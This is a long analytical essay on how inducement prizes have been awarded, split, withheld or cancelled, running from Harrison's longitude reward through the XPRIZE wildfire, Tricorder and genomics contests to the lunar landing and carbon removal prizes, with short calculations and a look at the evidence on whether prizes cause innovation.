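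Harrison was right that this was unfair. He then offered two ways to estimate the watch's rate. The first was to measure it over six weeks and apply the result to later periods, which a navigator could do before leaving port. The second was to average the whole trial, which would not help a sailor because the average isn't known until the trial is over. Harrison claimed that the watch passed by either method, but he left out the frosty weather and the trials in tilted positions, and did not print his calculations.

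Harrison also complained about the conditions. He said that the watch sat in a glass-lidded box by a south-east window while the thermometer was in the shade. The readings were supposed to be witnessed by elderly naval pensioners who, he said, could barely climb the hill. He added that the locks on the box could be picked with a bent nail.

The Commissioners wanted two more watches, but Harrison made only one, H5. George III had it tested for ten weeks at his private observatory at Kew. The Commissioners would not count the result, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The Harrisons appealed to the King and to Parliament, and in 1773, when Harrison was 80, Parliament paid him £8,750.

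| Date | Recipient | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1737–61 | Harrison | £3,250 | Grants to develop timekeepers |
| 1762 and 1764 | Harrison | £2,500 | Advances on the reward |
| 1765 | Mayer's widow | £3,000 | Lunar tables |
| 1765 | Euler | £300 | Theory behind the tables |
| 1765 | Harrison | £7,500 | Rest of the first half |
| 1773 | Harrison | £8,750 | Payment by Parliament |

Harrison's advances and later payments come to £18,750, £1,250 short of the full reward. The Commissioners had said they would deduct earlier payments from the second half, so the gap probably reflects a deduction for part of the old grants. The total usually given for Harrison is £23,065, about £1,000 more than these figures add up to, and the difference presumably covered expenses.

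In her 2015 article, Khan writes that 47 years passed before Harrison "actually received compensation", and that it came from a source other than the Board. That is true only of the final payment, as he had already received more than £13,000 in grants and rewards. Her point about the cost of running the scheme is better supported. Over its whole existence, the Board spent about £53,000 on awards and almost as much on salaries and other expenses.

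### Had Harrison already won?

Harrison's case rested on the 1714 Act. He accepted that the Commissioners could decide which ideas deserved help, but argued that the voyage to the West Indies was the "last grand Test" and that anyone who passed it was entitled to the money. He asked why Parliament had specified a test if the Commissioners could invent more whenever they liked. He also said that he had tried to get this entitlement confirmed in writing before the Barbados voyage. Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, told Harrison's son that a promise to pay Harrison if the watch succeeded would be "mere Tautology".

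The Commissioners wanted a method that ordinary ships could use. They had seen one excellent watch, made by a man in his seventies who was reluctant to explain it. If he had died in 1764, the public might have paid £20,000 for a single object that nobody could copy. The words "practicable and useful" gave the Commissioners some legal basis for asking for more, and it would have been irresponsible to ignore whether the watch could be copied.

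Harrison replied that there were only three ways his invention could be impracticable. The watch might not work, but the voyages had shown that it did. Other people might be unable to make it, but the watchmaker Thomas Mudge, who had seen him take it apart, told the House of Commons that he could make one just as good. Or it might cost too much, but Harrison thought the price would fall to about £100 within a few years. He argued that he shouldn't have to train "every indifferent Workman in the Nation" before he could be paid.

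Mudge's evidence supports both sides. It suggests that the method could spread, but Mudge could give that evidence only because the 1765 Act had made Harrison explain the watch.

The popular version of this story comes from Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995), which presents Harrison as a "lone genius" held back by the scientific establishment. A review in Plus Magazine says the book portrays Maskelyne as austere, puritanical and often petty. The historian Jim Bennett, writing for Oxford University Press (2017), thinks writers have maligned Maskelyne unjustly. Fellows of the Royal Society had encouraged Harrison from the 1730s and brought about the first meeting of the Commissioners. Harrison also had help from other craftsmen. Jefferys made the watch that led to H4, and repairs in 2008–09 revealed that others had made some of the parts in H1.

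Historians including Richard Dunn and Rebekah Higgitt have worked through the Board's archive in recent years. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) presents the dispute as one about how to test a timekeeper, how much an inventor must disclose, and whether others can reproduce the result. The Commissioners turned to legislation to defend their decisions, while the Harrisons lobbied and published pamphlets. Baker also blames bureaucracy. During the 1760s the Commissioners became a regular board with a secretary, and their slower, more careful procedures helped to sour a collaboration that had lasted decades.

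The Board's papers aren't a neutral record either. Cambridge Digital Library cautions that the minutes are incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, and that many from 1765 onward are based on Maskelyne's notes. Even if Maskelyne was scrupulously fair, he was a poor choice to test H4 because he was the leading advocate of the rival method. Harrison was therefore able to dismiss the bad results as sabotage.

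On balance, Harrison had the better claim to the money, although the Commissioners better understood what the public needed. They admitted that he had met the most precise condition in the 1714 Act. It was reasonable to want proof that others could make the watch, but Parliament should have asked for it before he spent most of his working life on the problem. In the terms used for other prizes, withholding the second half of the reward was a false rejection if the test was the voyage, but not if the test was whether the method was ready for general use.

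### One good watch and a method for every ship

The Commissioners found out whether another maker could copy H4 by hiring Larcum Kendall, one of the six experts, and paying him £500 for his copy, K1. Harrison complained that Kendall was paid in advance and did not have to guarantee that his watch would work. K1 did work, and Dunn notes in *John Harrison and the Board of Longitude go digital* that James Cook took it on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, along with three timekeepers by John Arnold.

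K1 proved that a first-rate craftsman could reproduce the watch with the original in front of him. It did not make the watch affordable, since at £500 each the whole £20,000 reward would have bought only 40. Kendall later reached Harrison's price by simplifying the design, receiving £200 for his second model and £100 for his third.

Arnold and another English maker, Thomas Earnshaw, made the marine chronometer practical for workshops to produce in quantity. Royal Museums Greenwich dates its wider use to the start of the 1800s, about four decades after H4 reached Jamaica. Bennett therefore doubts that Harrison solved the longitude problem "in a practical sense". This seems a little harsh. Although a ship's captain in 1780 still couldn't easily buy a chronometer, Harrison had shown that a portable timekeeper could be accurate enough, which Newton had doubted.

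Printers could copy the tables for the lunar method cheaply, and from 1766 Maskelyne published them every year in the *Nautical Almanac*, but each navigator had to learn to take the measurements and do the sums. H4 had nearly the opposite difficulty, since almost anyone could read it but very few people could make it. A voyage with an expert on board would not reveal either problem, because Maskelyne could get good results from the Moon and William Harrison could look after his father's watch whether or not an ordinary crew could do the same.

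Parliament's mistake in 1714 was to test a single performance when it wanted a method that many people could use. The voyage was a good test of accuracy, and half the reward could sensibly have depended on it. Parliament could have paid the other half once the inventor had published the design, two independent makers had built copies below a stated price, and ordinary officers had used them on several voyages. These terms are close to what the Commissioners wanted in 1765, but an inventor would have known them before starting work. He could have spent less time perfecting a single machine and more on making it easy to copy.

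Testing whether a method would spread would also have cost more and taken longer, and some inventors might not have entered. Even without such a test, Harrison worked for decades on grants. But a sponsor who can't afford the test should at least decide in advance to pay for a single success. Parliament rewrote the criteria in 1774, the year after it paid Harrison.

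## Modern prizes withheld, split or cancelled

Harrison's watch passed the test in the 1714 Act, but his judges then added requirements. In several recent XPRIZE competitions, no entrant passed the test, but some completed much of the task. On 23 September 2026, the XPRIZE Foundation announced $4.55 million of awards in its $11 million wildfire competition without paying either grand prize. It had done much the same with a medical device prize in 2017. In 2013, it cancelled its genomics prize weeks before the contest was due to start.

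### The wildfire competition

The competition opened in April 2023. Axios' *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires* (2023) reports that the Moore Foundation and PG&E, a Californian utility, were providing $10 million of the prize money, and the defence company Lockheed Martin was adding a $1 million bonus. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, said the same day that he would register, although the criterion for winning was not yet complete because XPRIZE and the competitors were still working out how to test the systems.

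XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the purse as a $3.5 million grand prize for each of two tracks, $3 million for milestones, and the bonus for accurate, precise and rapid detection. Teams in the first track had one minute to detect from space every fire in an area larger than some countries, and ten minutes to report on each. The second track was the ten-minute firefighting test over 1,000 square kilometres, which machines had to pass without human help.

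The starting point of the ten minutes matters a great deal, and the organisers' public descriptions of it varied. In an early draft of the design, XPRIZE started the clock once the fire was moving or had reached two metres across. The launch announcement on Business Wire gave teams ten minutes from detection, while the 2026 announcement that MyRadar reproduced gave them ten minutes from ignition. None of these is the rulebook. XPRIZE issued separate rules for each round, so the finalists presumably knew which definition applied.

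A rough calculation shows how much the definition changes the task. Suppose a drone flies at *v* kilometres an hour and the system needs *d* minutes to find and confirm a fire. If the clock starts at ignition, the drone can reach fires within a radius of:

*r* = *v* × (10 − *d*) ÷ 60

At 80 kilometres an hour, with four minutes for detection, the radius is 8 kilometres. One drone base then covers about 200 square kilometres, so a team needs at least five. If the clock starts at detection, the radius grows to 13.3 kilometres and two bases might almost be enough. But a team could then take an hour to notice the fire without losing any time, which would defeat much of the purpose. Both estimates are optimistic, since the drone would arrive with no time left to put out the fire.

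### Three teams in Alaska

More than 300 teams registered, but only 29 qualified for the autonomous track. XPRIZE tested 13 systems in the semifinals, then chose five finalists and awarded $750,000 in milestone money in January 2026, according to its *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026). By the June tests, three of the five were no longer competing: FireSwarm, Wildfire Quest and the American drone company Data Blanket. AURA Foresight, formed by two former semifinalist teams from Britain and Australia, had filled one of the empty places a few weeks earlier.

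Each remaining team had to watch the area for eight hours, during which the organisers would start as many as three fires. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes the tests in order and covers the equipment, but gives no results.

Anduril went first. Infrared sensors on a tower and on aircraft scanned the landscape, and its software combined their data and sent the nearest drone to drop balls of fire retardant. Mouallem reports that after its two misses, Anduril had less than two hours of its trial left. It turned down the judges' offer to let it skip detection and tried a third time, but did not win the grand prize.

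Two misses are only limited evidence of a poor detector. If a system finds a proportion *q* of fires and attempts are independent, it misses two in a row with probability (1 − *q*)². A system that finds half of all fires would miss both a quarter of the time, and one that finds 80% would miss both 4% of the time. So the misses make it unlikely that Anduril had an excellent detector that day, but it could easily have had a mediocre one. A small test can also let a weak system win. If one success in three attempts was enough to win, a system that could deal with only three fires in ten would have won about two times in three.

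AURA Foresight came second with what its co-lead Rob Vernon called the "Home Depot approach", after the American chain of hardware shops. The team mounted cameras on boom lifts to look for smoke and worked out a fire's position by comparing the views from different sites. A small commercial drone with a thermal camera then checked for decoys before larger drones went to drop suppressant.

Dryad Networks lost the first slot because its equipment was late, and went last. Its sensors detect the gases from a smouldering fire before any flames are visible. XPRIZE had planned to let teams place equipment in the test area beforehand, which suits gas sensors well because they have to be fairly near the fire.

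Dryad Networks (2026) reported that its sensors detected a small fire within minutes of ignition and that its drones "located and attacked" it without human involvement. The company did not say whether the drones put the fire out or how long the attempt took. Its chief executive, Carsten Brinkschulte, still called extinguishing fires before they become catastrophic "a reality".

### Who got the $4.55 million

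| Part of the purse | Offered | Awards announced in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grand prize, space track | $3.5m | $1.05m among five teams |
| Grand prize, autonomous track | $3.5m | $2.5m among three teams |
| Detection bonus | $1m | Probably $1m |
| Milestones | $3m | Separate awards, including $750,000 in January |

The awards in the two tracks add up to $3.55 million, but XPRIZE gave $4.55 million in total. The $1 million difference equals the Lockheed Martin bonus, so XPRIZE probably paid the bonus as well.

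Anduril received $2.2 million, by far the largest award. If this came entirely from the autonomous track, Dryad and AURA shared only $300,000. If it included the bonus, they shared $1.3 million, and Anduril won a detection prize despite failing to detect its first two fires. That would be less strange if its third attempt went well or the judges also counted earlier rounds, but there is no published score against which to check either explanation.

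The space track's finals took place in April in New South Wales, an area of more than 800,000 square kilometres. XPRIZE's separate *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) for that track describes eight teams working 12-hour days to find real bushfires and planned burns. The judges considered speed, accuracy, and how comprehensive and useful the reports were. MyRadar's $100,000 award was for commercial viability, not for finding every fire within a minute.

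### Why nobody won

In the version of their announcement that MyRadar reproduced, the organisers never plainly state that nobody won a grand prize. They call the recipients "awardees" and credit the autonomous teams with "distinct breakthroughs". The only explanation they offer is unspecified technical gaps in detecting fires from space, and they give even less detail about the autonomous track.

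The teams weren't much more forthcoming. The University of Sheffield (2026), a member of AURA Foresight, conceded that "there is still a lot to do for autonomous systems". Dryad announced its share under the title *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026). The title is defensible, since Dryad did win an award, but a fire chief who read nothing else could easily conclude that Dryad had met the full criterion.

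An outsider can't tell from these statements how close the entrants came. A drone that puts out the right fire in eleven minutes needs a small improvement or a slightly longer time limit, while a system that never finds the fire may need a new kind of sensor. Fire services and future sponsors would want to know which happened, and XPRIZE must have the timings.

### The Tricorder prize

In 2012 the Qualcomm Foundation, the charitable arm of an American chip company, offered $10 million for a device like the tricorder, the portable scanner in *Star Trek*. The device had to weigh no more than five pounds, measure five vital signs, and let people without medical training test themselves for twelve diseases, including diabetes, pneumonia and sleep apnoea. It also had to show when they had none of these diseases.

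A test that works well for a single disease can be a poor component of a tricorder, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of diseases tested. Suppose a device correctly rules out each of twelve diseases in 95% of the people who don't have it, and its errors are independent. The chance that it clears a healthy user of all twelve is 0.95¹², or 54%, so nearly half of healthy users would get at least one false alarm.

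Two teams reached the final stage, in which the University of California, San Diego tested the devices with consumers. Basil Harris, an emergency doctor in Pennsylvania, led Final Frontier Medical Devices, a small team that included several of his siblings and worked largely in its spare time. Chung-Kang Peng of Harvard Medical School led the much larger Dynamical Biomarkers Group, backed by the Taiwanese electronics company HTC.

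Both teams passed the usability test but not the diagnostic one. XPRIZE said they had "nearly" passed it, which is hard to interpret without a score for each disease. A device might have narrowly missed on all twelve diseases and need general refinement, or it might have done well on eleven and failed on pneumonia because of a specific fault.

In April 2017 XPRIZE gave Harris's team about $2.6 million and Peng's team $1 million, leaving roughly $6.4 million of the purse unpaid. The Qualcomm Foundation also committed about $3.8 million to further testing and development. This money probably helped the devices more than an unpaid purse would have. But unlike a prize, which the winner can spend on anything, it was a grant for future work, and the sponsor could influence how the teams spent it.

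Unlike Harrison, neither Tricorder team had met the required accuracy, so XPRIZE was entitled to pay them nothing. Its decision to list a grand prize winner anyway is harder to justify.

### The genomics prize

The Archon Genomics XPRIZE, which Diamandis cancelled in August 2013, required accuracy as well as speed and low cost. Under the original rules, a team could make no more than one error per 100,000 letters of DNA and had to cover at least 98% of each genome. The 2011 revision tightened the error limit to one in a million, which reduced the number of errors allowed across a human genome of about three billion letters from about 30,000 to 3,000.

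Diamandis cancelled the prize because companies could already sequence a genome for less than $5,000 in a few days, and costs were still falling. That was well under the original target of $10,000 but still above the revised target of $1,000. Five months later the sequencing company Illumina announced a system that it said would reach $1,000, so he was right that the industry didn't need his prize to bring down costs.

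But falling prices did not show that the market would also meet the prize's standard of quality. A researcher comparing thousands of genomes can tolerate some errors because many of them average out, but a doctor reading one patient's genome has more reason to worry about each one. Scientists did not publish the first human genome with no gaps until 2022, although the prize's 98% threshold was less demanding.

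The two registered teams, one from the sequencing-machine maker Ion Torrent and the other from the Harvard geneticist George Church's group, also had grounds for complaint. They had accepted a published offer, and XPRIZE withdrew it shortly before they could compete. If the contest had gone ahead and neither team had been good enough, the organisers would have paid for the testing but kept the $10 million. A successful entry would have given medicine an independent demonstration of very accurate sequencing.

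The best defence of cancelling the prize is that a winner might have collected $10 million for work it was doing anyway. This is persuasive for the cost target but less so for the accuracy target. XPRIZE could have dropped the cost target and kept the accuracy target, but it had already rewritten the rules once and attracted only two teams.

### Holding the line

Judges protect the sponsor's credibility with future entrants when they pay the grand prize only to an entry that meets the written criterion. A team that spends millions on the last and hardest part of a problem needs to know that a rival can't win by skipping it. Customers can also trust the prize more, because winning means the machine passed a known test.

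XPRIZE's *2026 Innovation Landscape Report* (2026) makes a further argument for strictness. It credits the wildfire competition's advances to its "rigid structural constraints", which required teams to combine detection with response, distinguish real fires from decoys, and do both without human help. Without such constraints, a company can build a good sensor and leave someone else to connect it to a drone. XPRIZE is assessing its own contest, but the argument is plausible because many of the hard problems arise in making the parts work together.

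When organisers strictly refuse to pay, outsiders can be sure only that no entrant passed on that occasion. They need the test data to learn why. Strictness can be foolish when the missed rule has little to do with the prize's goal, as with Lindbergh's late paperwork. It makes most sense for the requirements that users will depend on.

### Paying for partial progress

Partial awards help teams survive, which matters when entrants bear all their own costs. They also preserve goodwill. A team that reliably finds fires but can't yet put them out has made something valuable, and a sponsor that gives it nothing may attract fewer entrants next time.

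The case is weaker if the judges invent the awards afterwards. XPRIZE's published breakdown of the wildfire purse included grand prizes, milestones and a bonus, but no separate sum for near misses. Teams deciding whether to stay in the contest would have had to guess that such money might be available.

If a finalist thought it had a 5% chance of winning the $3.5 million grand prize, that chance was worth $175,000 on average. The three teams that stayed in the autonomous track shared $2.5 million, an average of about $830,000 each. A finalist that expected an award of that size if it missed the grand prize would have valued its place at about $970,000, more than five times the $175,000. Even with that expectation, FireSwarm might have preferred to look for customers.

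Consolation money also reduces the reward for finishing. A team that would get $830,000 for falling short gains only another $2.67 million by reaching the full goal, about a quarter less than the grand prize. That is probably worthwhile when few capable teams would otherwise enter, but less so when several strong teams are already close and need a reason to complete the work.

The obvious remedy is to publish the smaller awards in advance. Parliament did this in 1714 by setting three levels of accuracy, so an inventor could see what each improvement was worth. A wildfire prize could offer set amounts for finding a fire, reaching it and putting it out. Specialists might then collect the easier awards while nobody builds the whole system. This matters less when the parts are useful on their own. A fire service can use a good detector without a firefighting drone, but a lunar lander that can't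 complete its descent is of little use.

Partial payment can tell outsiders more than an unexplained refusal to pay if the judges say what each team achieved. Otherwise it tends to confuse them, because the recipients have an incentive to call themselves winners and the amount doesn't measure technical progress. Judges may also be rewarding commercial promise or a good earlier round.

### Closing the prize

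A sponsor can also close a prize, as XPRIZE did with its genomics prize and Richard Branson did with his Virgin Earth Challenge for removing greenhouse gases from the air. This is the right choice when the goal has become worthless or the market will reach it without help. Keeping the prize open just to look consistent would waste the entrants' money as well as the sponsor's.

Closing a prize damages credibility most when teams have already spent money relying on the offer. They can't tell whether the sponsor has honestly changed its mind or wants to avoid paying. Reimbursing their documented costs would help, as would letting registered teams take the test for a smaller award.

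Cancelling a prize also leaves outsiders with the least evidence about the problem, because it stops the attempts that would have provided it. Cancelling the genomics prize confirmed that sequencing was getting cheaper, which was already clear from price lists, but didn't show whether Ion Torrent or Church's group could have met the accuracy limit. In 2006, XPRIZE could have written into the rules that the prize would lapse if the commercial price of a genome fell below a stated figure before a stated date. Teams could then have watched the price and decided when to stop.

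## What unwon prizes left behind

XPRIZE argued in 2018 that its lunar prize had worked without a winner because it had helped start a commercial space industry. By December 2026, two companies had put three private landers on the Moon, but neither had competed for the prize. Former prize teams had flown four missions and lost all of them.

### The lunar teams after 2018

| Launched | Lander | Company | Former prize team? | Result |
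|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Beresheet | SpaceIL | Yes | Crashed |
| December 2022 | Hakuto-R Mission 1 | ispace | Yes | Crashed, April 2023 |
| January 2024 | Peregrine | Astrobotic | Yes | Never reached the Moon |
| February 2024 | Odysseus | Intuitive Machines | No | Landed, but tipped over |
| January 2025 | Blue Ghost | Firefly Aerospace | No | Landed and worked |
| January 2025 | Resilience | ispace | Yes | Crashed, June 2025 |
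| February 2025 | Athena | Intuitive Machines | No | Landed on its side |

SpaceIL came closest to the kind of landing the prize was meant to reward. Its Beresheet lander reached lunar orbit, but the main engine failed during the descent. XPRIZE (2019) gave the team $1 million anyway, from its own funds, and called itself the "catalyst" for the mission. That description seems fair, since three engineers had founded SpaceIL to compete for the prize.

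SpaceIL planned a second mission with two landers and an orbiter for about $100 million, roughly what the first had cost. Its donors put in $45 million and then stopped in 2023. CTech's *Beresheet 2 lunar mission loses chief donors* attributes their decision to the economic and social situation in Israel. The war that broke out that October made them even harder to replace. According to Ynetnews' *From moonshot to funding freeze*, SpaceIL suspended the engineering work after a final funding deadline in March 2025 and laid off about 25 people. It kept its school programmes, since education had always been one of its aims.

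Hakuto's parent company, ispace, has lasted better. It built two landers of its own and lost both, the first because its software misjudged the height above the ground and the second because a laser rangefinder was too slow. It plans to launch a new lander in 2028 on a rocket made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026), which says that a Japanese government grant is helping to fund the lander. The company has also bought 500 kg of cargo space for $50 million on a SpaceX Starship that is supposed to reach the Moon by 2030 (The News International, *Japan's ispace partners with SpaceX Starship for moon ride-share missions*, 2026). SpaceX will handle the landing on that mission.

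Astrobotic, which had left the contest in 2016, launched Peregrine with NASA as its main customer. About an hour and a half after the lander separated from its rocket, a valve failed to close properly and helium flooded a propellant tank, according to Space Daily's *Astrobotic spent 19 years building lunar landers without a venture-capital war chest* (2026). In June 2026, after 19 years in the business, the company agreed to sell itself to Voyager Technologies, an American space firm, for $162 million. That was less than the $199.5 million NASA had originally agreed to pay for Astrobotic's next delivery alone.

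Voyager now owns the lander for that delivery, Griffin-1. NASA (2026) reports that it had passed nearly three months of environmental tests by October. 方 (2026) reports in *美民間登月任務Griffin-1將啟動 載運數十年來首台美國月球車* that Voyager expects to launch it in January 2027. The lander will carry a rover called FLIP, which could become the first private vehicle to drive the 500 metres that Google wanted. The mission still wouldn't have qualified for Google's money, because NASA is paying far more than a tenth of the cost.

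Moon Express won a place on NASA's first list of approved delivery companies in 2018, but it never received an order and has not flown. TeamIndus hoped to reach the Moon through OrbitBeyond, an American company that planned to use TeamIndus's lander. NASA gave OrbitBeyond a contract in 2019, but the company backed out that year, according to the space blog Behind the Black. No TeamIndus lander has flown.

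So the former teams failed in all four of their landing attempts, and the outsiders succeeded in all three of theirs. If a company's history with the prize made no difference, the chance of all three successful landings going to outsiders would be one in 35. But this counts two landers that ended up on their sides as successes. If only Blue Ghost counts, the chance of an outsider having the one success is three in seven, which is no evidence that history with the prize mattered. The outsiders could also learn from the crash of SpaceIL's lander, which flew five years before any of theirs.

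### From Beresheet to Blue Ghost

Firefly Aerospace may have learned a good deal from Beresheet. SpaceNews reports that Israel Aerospace Industries, which built the lander, licensed the technology to Firefly in July 2019, three months after the crash. Firefly planned to build an American version called Genesis and advertised the design as "flight-proven", which was accurate except for the failed landing.

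Firefly then changed plans and flew Blue Ghost. The Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education organisation, says that Blue Ghost resembles Beresheet because the Israeli company worked on at least an early version. But Blue Ghost weighs about three times as much without fuel, and NASA credits Firefly with designing it at its own site in Texas. The prize therefore plausibly deserves some of the credit for the first fully successful private landing. An engineer would have to compare the two designs part by part to settle how much.

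### The money XPRIZE counts

The $300 million in the 2018 statement that GeekWire printed explicitly included government contracts. XPRIZE now describes a higher figure, $420 million, as "private investment" on its contest page. If that total includes the earlier $300 million, some of it isn't private. XPRIZE doesn't explain when the other $120 million arrived or who provided it.

Nearly a third of the 2018 total was $90 million that ispace raised for later missions. Without it, the teams had raised about $210 million, seven times the purse instead of ten. Even seven could be too high, because the companies may not have spent all of that money on trying to win.

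According to the page, teams also received more than $300 million of NASA contracts after the contest. Astrobotic won most of this through its two main delivery contracts, originally worth $79.5 million and $199.5 million, or $279 million together. Astrobotic was founded to compete for the prize, which deserves credit for producing a company that could later win such work. But NASA had already decided to buy deliveries and had other bidders, so without Astrobotic it would probably have spent much of the money on another company's lander. It would therefore be a mistake to add the contracts to the investment and conclude that the prize brought $720 million into the industry.

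### Who founded Intuitive Machines

XPRIZE's most striking claim is that "former competitors" founded Intuitive Machines, whose Odysseus was the first private craft to land on the Moon. If this were true, the unwon prize would have led fairly directly to the achievement it was meant to reward.

XPRIZE's claim appears to be false. Intuitive Machines says that Stephen Altemus, Kam Ghaffarian and Tim Crain founded it in 2013. Altemus was deputy director of NASA's Johnson Space Center until June of that year, according to Intuitive Machines' *Stephen Altemus*, and had run its engineering for six years before that. Crain also came from Johnson, where he worked on an experimental lander, and Ghaffarian had built up a large NASA contractor. None of them led a team in the lunar contest, and their company never entered it. Some of its employees may have worked for prize teams, but that would support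 only a much weaker claim.

The founders' careers point to NASA as the source of the expertise.

### The case for crediting NASA

In November 2018, eight months after the prize expired, NASA approved nine companies to bid for deliveries to the Moon. The contracts could total $2.6 billion over ten years (Reints, 2018). NASA (2018) expected to be "one of many customers", but eight years later it is still by far the most important. It has raised the limit on the original programme to $4.2 billion and approved eight companies for a successor worth up to $10 billion, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). One of the eight is ispace's American subsidiary, though approval only allows it to bid, according to sorae's *ispace米国法人、NASA「CLPS 2」の契約事業者に選定 月面輸送の主契約者として提案可能に* (2026).

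NASA's offer also solved the financing problem that had stopped the finalists. The Griffin-1 contract was worth ten times Google's grand prize, and NASA pays in instalments as a company builds its lander.

Bob Richards of Moon Express, who had spent a decade in the contest, told Ars Technica (2018) that NASA was providing "a critical priming of the pump". Without it, he said, most companies could not raise enough capital. Altemus praised the programme similarly in testimony to Congress. Both men stood to gain from more NASA spending, which is a reason to discount their praise somewhat, but Richards had no obvious motive to play down the prize.

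The best argument for the Google Lunar X Prize is that it helped give NASA companies to buy lunar landings from. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Picks Nine Companies for Commercial Lunar Lander Missions* notes that two of the nine, Astrobotic and Moon Express, had competed for the prize. By July 2019, three more, OrbitBeyond, Draper and Firefly, had arranged to use landers from TeamIndus, ispace and the builder of Beresheet. So five of the nine drew on work that began in the contest, when NASA was not buying lunar landings.

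Most of these arrangements came to little. OrbitBeyond withdrew, Moon Express got no orders, and Aviation Week's *Ispace-U.S., Draper To End NASA CLPS Lunar Lander Partnership* reports that Draper and ispace plan to part. NASA had also helped companies before 2018, giving Astrobotic, Moon Express and a third company, Masten Space Systems, free technical support from 2014. According to Foust's *Three ways to the Moon*, Masten had come through a different competition, winning more than $1 million in a NASA-backed prize for rockets that could take off and land on Earth. So a prize that was won also supplied NASA with a bidder, though Masten went bankrupt in 2022.

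NASA requires its contractors to assemble their landers in the United States, so it could not easily pay foreign teams. Their results help separate the two explanations. If the prize was enough to create an industry, the Israeli, Indian and Japanese teams should have done about as well as the American companies. But SpaceIL ran out of donors, TeamIndus stalled, and ispace has continued with help from the Japanese government. This favours the view that a company needs government support, although three teams can't prove much. However, ispace raised its $90 million almost a year before NASA approved any company, so NASA's orders cannot explain that investment. Its backers may have been anticipating such orders.

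Documents would help more. NASA's planning papers from 2017 and 2018 would show whether officials chose to buy commercial landings because they had watched the prize teams or would have done so anyway. Investors' memos would show what income they expected and from whom. It would also help to follow the groups that seriously considered entering the contest but stayed out. If they went on to build landers as often as the entrants did, the prize added little.

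On the present evidence, the prize started two serious companies, SpaceIL and Astrobotic, and kept several other groups working on landers. That is an achievement for a prize nobody won, but the prize did not create an industry, and most of the demand for landers seems to have come from NASA.

### Two prizes for removing carbon dioxide

Richard Branson's Virgin Earth Challenge can be compared with a later prize for nearly the same goal, which another sponsor paid out. In February 2007 Branson offered $25 million for a commercially viable design that would remove greenhouse gases from the air for at least ten years without doing other harm. According to press reports, the design had to remove about a billion tonnes a year. The organisers named eleven finalists in 2011, and Branson closed the contest in 2019 without a winner.

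Elon Musk funded a $100 million carbon removal prize through XPRIZE, which opened in 2021. A finalist had to remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, estimate its costs at a million tonnes, and explain how it could reach billions of tonnes. Mati Carbon won the $50 million grand prize in April 2025. It spreads crushed basalt on small farms in India, where the rock reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater.

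| Method | Virgin finalists, 2011 | XPRIZE final awards, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crushed rock | Smart Stones | Mati Carbon, $50m; UNDO, $5m |
| Biochar (charcoal mixed into soil) | Three companies | NetZero, $15m |
| Machines that filter the air | Five companies, including Climeworks and Carbon Engineering | Project Hajar, $1m |
| Burying organic waste | None | Vaulted Deep, $8m |
| Changing seawater chemistry | None | Planetary, $1m |
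| Burning plants for energy and storing the carbon | Biorecro | None |
| Managed grazing | Savory Institute | None |

The ideas carried over much better than the firms. None of Branson's eleven finalists received a final award from XPRIZE, but the top two winners used methods on his list. They could have learned of these methods without the Virgin Earth Challenge, because scientists had published papers proposing both crushed rock and biochar before 2007.

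Some of Branson's finalists prospered without winning. Occidental, an American oil company, agreed to buy Carbon Engineering for $1.1 billion in 2023, and Climeworks built two plants in Iceland. If Branson counted as XPRIZE does, he could claim that sale as a return of 44 times the prize money he offered but never paid. But Carbon Engineering had other backers, including Bill Gates, and nobody has shown that it would have failed without a place on Branson's list.

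The second prize probably had a winner mainly because it required less and funded teams earlier, rather than because its purse was larger. At an optimistic $100 a tonne, removing a billion tonnes a year would cost $100 billion, or 4,000 times what Branson offered. Such a scheme could be commercially viable only if governments or companies agreed to pay for the removal, which entrants couldn't control. XPRIZE asked for 1,000 tonnes, which even at $1,000 a tonne costs only $1 million. It also gave fifteen teams $1 million each in 2022, when they still had most of the work to do.

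Customers had also started to appear by then. In the same year, a group of companies including Stripe and Alphabet promised to spend $925 million on carbon removal by 2030, more than nine times the XPRIZE purse. As with NASA and the lunar teams, it is hard to say how much of the later progress came from the prize and how much from the buyers.

Branson could probably have awarded his prize if he had asked for less. In 2017, two years before he closed the contest, Climeworks opened a plant near Zurich that could capture about 900 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It sold the gas to a greenhouse, so most of it went back into the air, but a prize for storing the first 1,000 tonnes might have given the company a reason to put it underground.

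## What the data say about which prizes succeed

Branson's and Musk's carbon prizes differed in purse, goal, date and customers, so comparing them can only suggest which difference mattered. Studies of many prizes could tell us more, but there are few. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) reviewed the evidence for the research group Rethink Priorities in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* They found only one study that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause more innovation, and it concerns English farm machinery. They also cite Sigurdson (2021), who found no rigorous quantitative study of how large modern prizes affect innovation beyond producing the winning entry. The best evidence therefore comes from contests that were much smaller or much older than XPRIZE's.

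### Paid, solved and caused

Three outcomes are easy to confuse: the sponsor paid the prize, somebody solved the problem, and the prize caused the solution. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan 2017) describes several cases from the Royal Society of Arts in the 1760s in which these outcomes did not occur together. The society paid for two methods of dyeing cloth Turkey red, but neither did what it wanted. In 1763 it paid Henry Houseman for marbled paper, although he already held a patent on the method. It also offered a premium for catching rats and paid nobody, although several people applied and some of them presumably could catch rats. The applicants made their living from secret methods and would not describe them fully for so small a sum.

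A prize can also cause work that it never pays for, as Google's did with SpaceIL's lander.

Of the three outcomes, payment is the easiest to measure and causation is by far the hardest. Williams calls estimating causation the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes, and she thinks the evidence available to policymakers is very limited.

### 166 problems that company laboratories could not solve

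InnoCentive, a company that began inside the drug maker Eli Lilly, lets firms post research problems online for anyone to attempt. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 problems that 26 firms posted on the site in its first few years. The firms' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, in some cases for years. The median award was $25,000, and solvers typically had a few months to submit a solution.

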